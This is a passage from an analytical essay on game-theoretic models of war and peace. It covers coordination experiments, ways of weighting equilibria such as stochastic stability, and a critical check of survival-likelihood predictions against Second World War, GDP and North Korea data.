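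A promise by outsiders to end any war after a delay works in a similar way. With full information, it makes peace harder because an attacker no longer faces a long war. When each country doubts what the other will do, the promise also reduces what a victim stands to lose, so it can make peace easier if victims of a surprise attack would otherwise fall further and further behind.

These conditions determine when peace is possible, but they don't guarantee it. Constant attack is always an equilibrium of this game, because a group that expects an attack would rather attack too. Doubt rules out fragile peaceful equilibria but not constant attack, whereas in van Damme and Carlsson's one-period game it can rule out either equilibrium.

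### Coordination in the laboratory

The best-known evidence on how people deal with this kind of doubt comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Crawford (1991) describes their design and results in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*.

Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. Each student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and the equilibrium at 7 is payoff dominant.

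The students' first choices varied widely, but 72% of them had moved to the lowest effort, 1, within ten rounds. When van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort, 84% chose the highest effort, 7, immediately, and 96% had done so by the fifth round. When the researchers restored the cost, 84% of the students dropped to 1 within five rounds, even though they had just seen the group do better.

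Choosing a high effort is very risky in a large group. Suppose a student in a group of 15 has to choose between 7 and 1, and thinks each of the others will independently choose 7 with 95% probability and 1 otherwise. The chance that all 14 others choose 7 is only 49%, so the student does slightly better on average by choosing 1.

For two people choosing between 7 and 1, the products of losses are equal, so risk dominance favours neither. In the experiment, 90% of students in fixed pairs reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When students changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. Dealing with the same partner repeatedly therefore seems to matter as well as the number of people, and rival countries usually do deal with each other repeatedly.

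Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) point out that the original conclusion about large groups rests on only seven independent observations. *When and Why?*, a survey by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), reports that others have since replicated it. The survey nevertheless concludes that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. People coordinate better when high effort costs less or pays more, when they play for more rounds, and when they can raise their effort in smaller steps.

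Devetag and Ortmann also describe a two-player game by Russell Cooper and colleagues that is closer to the arms-choice matrix. A safe choice always earned 800 points. A risky choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and nothing if only one did, so it had the higher expected score only if a player was more than 80% sure that the other would make it too. When players could not communicate, they often failed to reach the better equilibrium. Letting one player send a message helped only partly, but letting both do so eliminated the problem.

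Aumann's objection is weaker here than in the arms-choice matrix, because a player who intends to play safe gets 800 whatever the other does and so gains nothing by lying.

### Rockets and first strikes

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) ran an arms-race experiment with 228 students in Australia. The students played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, each student earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one rocket for AU$1. In any round, a student could also pay AU$1.50 to strike.

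If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all previous lottery earnings and 90% of future ones, and could never strike back. If both had the same number, a strike ruined both, and if the striker had fewer, it ruined only the striker. Strikes brought the striker no money, so students who cared only about their earnings, and knew the same was true of each other, would never strike or buy rockets. Reasoning back from the last round leads only to this outcome.

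| Version of the game | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Each student sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets hidden from the other student | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| Rockets visible, one student starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| The same head start, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

In the first version, 12 pairs bought a rocket in every round and never fought. In the other 17, one student got ahead, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike, usually immediately. Since striking wasn't profitable, Abbink and colleagues attribute most of the strikes to fear, though students had nothing left to fear in the last round and three still struck then.

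Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer, because a student who struck without knowing the other's strength risked ruin. In the models above, doubt about what a rival will do encourages countries to attack first, but the students also doubted whether an attack would succeed, which gave them a reason to wait.

In the version with trade, students could also divide AU$7 between them in every round until someone struck. This made peace more valuable and strikes less common, as Chassang and Padro i Miquel would predict. Trade had no clear effect on how much students spent on rockets.

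Abbink and colleagues' claim that inequality may help peace is about large gaps, which leave neither side much to gain by striking first. The half-rocket head start led to the most strikes. With a gap that small, the student who was behind could take the lead with a single purchase, so the leader had good reason to strike early. Of the 21 strikes, 15 happened at a gap of half a rocket, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half. This fits the theory, but Abbink and colleagues didn't assign the larger gaps at random, and pairs that were more peaceful to begin with may have lasted long enough to develop them.

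## Weighting equilibria by how often play reaches them, and checking against history

The criteria so far try to select one equilibrium or one kind of equilibrium. An analyst can instead assign a probability to every equilibrium and report, for example, a 70% chance that a country survives.

In 2017, Li and colleagues avoided probabilities by asking whether a country survives in at least one outcome class, or in all of them. The first question is of little use under the 2025 payoffs, because every country survives in at least one equilibrium of every game. The second helps when the answer is yes, but in the two-neighbour example the answer is no for all three countries. To say more about them, an analyst has to decide how much weight to give each equilibrium.

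### Weighting by the size of the region

In 2018, Li and colleagues proposed weighting each outcome class by its volume, the amount of space its equilibria fill when power is divisible. The two-neighbour example is small enough that we can calculate the volumes by hand.

Suppose country 1 sends $a$ units against country 2 and country 3 sends $d$, where $a$ and $d$ can each be any amount from 0 to 5. The possible pairs $(a, d)$ form a square of area 25.

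- The neighbours hold back in equilibrium if $a$ and $d$ are both below 4, which gives a smaller square with an area of 16.
- They apply joint pressure if $a + d$ is at least 9. These pairs form a triangle in the corner of the square, with two sides of length 1 and an area of 0.5.
- The other 8.5 contains no equilibria.

Country 2's best replies are the same in both cases, so they multiply both areas by the same factor. Holding back therefore gets 16/16.5, or 97%, of the weight, and joint pressure gets 3%. Country 2 is precarious only on the line where $a + d$ is exactly 9. A line has no area, so the payoff-dominant equilibria get no weight.

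The published list of equilibria for this example does not include holding back. An analyst who computed volumes from that list would conclude that country 2 has no chance of surviving, but the correct figure by this method is 97%.

The method's main weakness is that it gives countries no reason to play equilibria in proportion to their volume. Equilibria in which the neighbours hold back fill a large region only because there are many ways to send too little. If a country loses 0.1 points for each unit it sends to attack, only six whole-number equilibria remain. The neighbours hold back in two of them, so counting equilibria would give holding back a weight of one third.

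### Weighting by where play ends up

Suppose instead that the countries start from a random allocation and take turns changing it, each moving only when it strictly gains. The weight of an equilibrium is then the chance that play ends there.

If both neighbours start below 4 units, neither can gain by moving, so they stay where they are. If either starts at 4 or more, the other gains by joining in, unless they already apply joint pressure. If power is divisible and every pair of starting attacks is equally likely, the neighbours end up holding back with probability 16/25 (64%) and applying joint pressure with probability 36%.

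The two methods can disagree by more than this. Suppose the neighbours have power $p$ each and country 2 has power $P$, with $p < P \le 2p$. The areas are then $(P-p)^2$ for holding back and $(2p-P)^2/2$ for joint pressure, while the chance that a random start leads to holding back is $(P-p)^2/p^2$. With $p = 5$ and $P = 8$, holding back gets a weight of 82% by area and 36% by random starts.

This weighting at least describes something countries might do, but it also depends on how the random starting point is chosen. With whole units, 16 of the 36 possible pairs of attacks lead to holding back, so the figure is 44% instead of 64%. If a program places each unit separately, with an even chance of sending it to attack or keeping it in reserve, most countries start near the middle of their range and the figure is 66%. If every country starts with all its power in reserve, as in peacetime, the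 neighbours always hold back.

### Weighting by rare mistakes

Stochastic stability removes the influence of the starting point. Peyton Young developed the method in 1993, building on his earlier work with Dean Foster. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published a similar method the same year.

Players repeatedly revise their choices. They usually choose a best reply, but with a small probability they make a mistake and choose at random. Mistakes can carry play from any equilibrium to any other, so over a very long time the share of time spent at each one does not depend on where play started. As mistakes become rarer, play spends almost all its time at equilibria that take many mistakes to leave and few to reach, which are called stochastically stable. To find them, an analyst counts the fewest mistakes that could move play from each equilibrium to each other one. For every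 equilibrium, the analyst then finds the set of routes leading to it from all the others that needs the fewest mistakes in total. The equilibria with the lowest total are stochastically stable.

In the arms-choice matrix, if 30 countries meet at random, arming is the better choice once more than a third of a country's rivals arm. About 10 countries would have to arm by mistake to end a general peace, and about 20 would have to disarm by mistake to restore it. Universal arming is therefore stochastically stable, and risk dominance selects it too. However, peace could last a very long time before enough countries make that mistake together. If each country arms by mistake in 1% of rounds, 10 or more do so in the same round about once in four trillion rounds.

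In the two-neighbour example, the wait is much shorter. Suppose attacks are free, countries otherwise move only when they gain, and a mistaken neighbour is equally likely to send any whole number of units from 0 to 5. One mistake can end holding back. If country 3 sends 4 units by accident, country 1 gains by adding 5, and country 3 then has no reason to withdraw. Ending joint pressure takes two mistakes, because a neighbour that drops out alone wants to return. If 1% of turns are mistakes, about one in 300 of the neighbours' turns starts a move from holding back to joint pressure, while only about one in 22,500 starts the reverse.

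So joint pressure is stochastically stable. If a neighbour that rejoins picks at random among its best replies, play spends equal time at each of the three pairs of attacks that total at least 9, and country 2 survives two thirds of the time.

| Weighting in the two-neighbour example, with free attacks | Neighbours hold back | Country 2 survives |
|---|---|---|
| Area, divisible power | 97% | 97% |
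| Number of whole-number equilibria | 84% | 95% |
| Random start, divisible power | 64% | 64% to 98% |
| Random start, whole units | 44% | 86% |
| Rare mistakes, whole units | 0% | 67% |

The range in the third row comes from ties. A neighbour that joins in may send exactly enough to make country 2 precarious, or it may pick at random among all sufficient amounts, which almost always puts country 2 in danger.

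Stochastic stability also needs assumptions that the power allocation game doesn't supply. Suppose each unit used to attack lowers a neighbour's payoff by 0.1 points. A neighbour left attacking alone would then rather withdraw, so a single mistake can start or end a joint attack. Of the six amounts a neighbour could send by mistake, four are too small to sustain a joint attack and two are large enough to start one. If all six are equally likely, the neighbours hold back two thirds of the time. If small mistakes are likelier than large ones, they hold back even more often, because a slip from 4 units to 3 can end a joint attack, while starting one takes a jump from 0 to at least 4.

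In games without friends, the calculation is easy if we model mistakes by assuming that a country's odds of choosing one allocation over another rise exponentially with the difference in payoff. The time play spends at each allocation then depends only on the game's potential, which is the number of countries that are not safe. In the three-enemies example, the potential is highest when all countries are precarious, so the class of allocations where this happens is stochastically stable as well as payoff dominant. But that class contains only 3 of the 18,900 possible allocations, so mistakes have to be very rare before play spends most of its time there.

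When some countries are friends, the game may have no potential function, and best replies may cycle. An analyst would then have to count the mistakes needed to move between cycles as well as between equilibria. Nobody appears to have done this for a network of real countries.

### Survival likelihood

*Nash-equilibrium Seeking Algorithm for Power-Allocation Games on Networks of International Relations* (Zhang, Li and Mei, 2025) used random starting points in the simulation of real countries described earlier. A country's survival likelihood is the share of the resulting equilibria in which it is not in danger.

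They also define survival likelihood as a share of all the game's equilibria, which counts each equilibrium once, whereas a simulation counts an equilibrium every time a run ends there. For country 2, the first method gives 95% and the second gives 86%, as shown in the table above.

A country with a survival likelihood of 0 may therefore still survive in some equilibria. Japan's likelihood for 1939 is 0 because the simulation never ended in an equilibrium where Japan survived, but the theorem of Zhang and colleagues guarantees that there is one in which every country survives.

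### Testing the model on the Second World War

Zhang and colleagues computed survival likelihoods for each year from 1939 to 1945, using data from the Correlates of War project, an academic database on international conflict. They measured each country's power with an index that averages its shares of the world's total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. They counted two countries as friends if cooperative incidents between them outnumbered conflicts that year, and as enemies if the reverse was true.

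If a country's likelihood was above 0.5, they predicted no war on its territory in the following year. They report that these predictions were right more than 74% of the time every year and 76.8% on average. They call this competitive because earlier quantitative studies typically reach 60% to 75% accuracy.

Their printed tables give slightly lower figures, between 72% and 79%, averaging 75.5%. More importantly, most countries had no war at home even in these years, so a forecaster who always predicted "no war" would have done better every time.

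| Year | Countries | War at home | Model correct | Always "no war" correct | Wars the model predicted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 62 | 4 | 45 (73%) | 58 (94%) | 2 | 15 |
| 1940 | 60 | 12 | 47 (78%) | 48 (80%) | 10 | 11 |
| 1941 | 53 | 9 | 38 (72%) | 44 (83%) | 6 | 12 |
| 1942 | 51 | 6 | 39 (76%) | 45 (88%) | 6 | 12 |
| 1943 | 50 | 6 | 37 (74%) | 44 (88%) | 5 | 12 |
| 1944 | 56 | 10 | 43 (77%) | 46 (82%) | 6 | 9 |
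| 1945 | 61 | 10 | 48 (79%) | 51 (84%) | 5 | 8 |

Accuracy is a harsh measure when wars are uncommon, because always predicting "no war" scores well without identifying any. The model's likelihoods do carry some information, since over the seven years it predicted war in 40 of the 57 cases where one occurred (70%) and in 79 of the 336 cases where none did (24%).

However, this information is probably not about the future. The tables are supposed to show whether each country had a war at home in the following year, but the entries fit the same year. The 1939 table marks war in Poland, Finland, Albania and Spain, but not in Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands or France, which Germany invaded in 1940. The 1945 table still marks war in Germany and France. The model also takes its friendships and hostilities from incidents in that same year, so it may be detecting wars that are already in its data.

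A fairer test compares each year's likelihoods with the next year's table. The likelihoods for 1939 predict the wars of 1940 well, picking out 8 of the 12 countries with a war at home, with 8 false alarms among the other 48. That is 80% correct, the same as always predicting "no war", but a government would have found the list of 16 threatened countries much more useful. The likelihoods for 1940 fail to predict the wars of 1941. They pick out a quarter of the countries with a war at home (2 of 8) and a quarter of those without (11 of 44).

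### What the misses have in common

Some errors are in the historical record. The tables show no war in China in any of the seven years, although Japanese and Chinese armies fought there throughout, and none in the Soviet Union in 1941 or 1942. The model gave both countries a likelihood of 1 in those years, so each of these errors counts in its favour. The error for Egypt in 1942 counts against the model, which gave Egypt a likelihood of 0. The table shows no war there, although El Alamein was fought that year.

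The relations are also sometimes implausible. Counting incidents makes Germany and Italy enemies in 1939 and 1940, although they signed a military alliance in May 1939. It also makes Britain and the United States enemies in those years.

Other errors come from the game itself. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa are in danger in most of the equilibria for every year, which accounts for 21 of the 79 false alarms. Much of this is probably because attacks in the power allocation game arrive at full strength however far they travel.

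Poland's likelihood in 1939 was 0.845, just before Germany and the Soviet Union divided it. Poland may look secure in the model because the game lets a country's friends send it all their power at once, whereas Britain and France declared war on Germany but did little to help Poland on the ground. The prediction could be wrong even if the allies' help had not failed, because an attack that leaves a country precarious is still a war.

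The test measures only whether there was war in a country, which is different from whether the country's survival was in danger. Japan's likelihood was close to 0 in every year, which the test counts as a mistake until 1941 and as a success from 1942. Japan eventually lost the war, so the early predictions may have been better than their score. Similarly, the model gave France a likelihood of 0.99 in 1944, which the test counts as a failure because there was fighting in France, although that fighting was liberating the country.

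### How much the cut-off and the starts matter

Zhang and colleagues point out that most likelihoods are close to 0 or 1, so moving the cut-off from 0.5 changes few predictions. This also suggests that, for most countries, it matters little which equilibrium the simulation finds.

The year 1941 is an exception. Nine countries in Central America and the Caribbean have likelihoods between 0.44 and 0.57, and none of them had a war at home. Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the share of countries the model classifies correctly that year from 77% to 60%. These nine countries survive in about half of the runs, so a different way of drawing the starting allocations could easily move them all to the same side of the cut-off.

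Even likelihoods near 0 or 1 can depend on how the runs start, because they show only that runs from one kind of random start agree with each other. In the two-neighbour example, country 2's likelihood of being safe would be 1 if every run started with all power in reserve, and 0 if every run started with all power committed to attacks. An analyst could check for this by repeating the simulation from peacetime allocations, from full mobilisation and from the previous year's equilibrium.

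### Predicting economic growth

Zhang and colleagues ran a second test for 1955 to 2002 to support their assumption that safe countries gain power and countries in danger lose it. They measured power by GDP, using data from the Penn World Table, a database of national incomes. If a country's survival likelihood was above 0.5, they predicted that its GDP would grow in the following year. They report an average accuracy of 80.79%.

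Most economies grow in most years, so the natural baseline is to predict growth everywhere. In the table for 1955, this baseline is right for 46 of the 50 countries, or 92%. The model was right for 42, or 84%. It predicted decline in Ecuador, Peru, Sweden and Israel, which all grew, and growth in the four countries that shrank.

The country-level tables for 1967, 1979 and 1991 show the same pattern. Across all four years, the model predicted decline 17 times and was right three times, for Iran and Cambodia in 1979 and Iraq in 1991. Predicting growth for every country would have been right about one to four more countries in each year.

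The model's accuracy therefore mostly reflects how many economies happened to be growing. It fell below 70% only in 1975 and from 1981 to 1983, with a low of 58% in 1983. These were bad years for the world economy, and the model cannot predict recessions. A better test would be whether countries with low survival likelihoods grew more slowly than others in the same year, after controlling for the previous year's growth. With so few countries below the cut-off, even that test might need several decades of data to detect an effect.

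### The North Korean crisis

In 2018, Li and colleagues applied an earlier version of the simulation to the crisis over North Korea's nuclear weapons. The players were North Korea, South Korea, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. The study took each country's power from the 2012 figures of the index used in the wartime test. That index put China at 0.218, the United States at 0.139 and North Korea at 0.013.

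The simulation used randomly drawn friendships and hostilities instead of the countries' actual relations, with a random weight for how much each relation mattered. It ran from 10,000 starting allocations. The paper reports results for two of these random sets of relations and weights.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's friends | United States | South Korea |
| North Korea's enemies | China, Russia, South Korea | China, Japan |
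| North Korea survives | 99.71% | 88.29% |
| North Korea is safe | 0% | 6.26% |
| Lowest survival rate among the others | 100% | 96.26% (Japan) |

In the first world, North Korea is never safe but nearly always survives, even though one of its enemies, China, has 17 times its power. This is possible because an enemy gains as much from making North Korea precarious as from putting it in danger. If China wanted to destroy North Korea, or simply sent more than it needed to, the survival rate could be much lower.

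Neither world resembles 2017, when China was North Korea's treaty ally and the United States was allied with Japan, whereas the United States and Japan are enemies in the first world. North Korea's survival is not evidence for a model of a world in which the United States protects it.

Li and colleagues hoped governments could use such simulations to learn which changes in their surroundings would benefit them. The two random worlds differ in most of their relations and in all of the weights, so nobody can tell which change lowered North Korea's survival rate by 11 points. An analyst could instead start from the actual alliances of 2017 and change one relation at a time.
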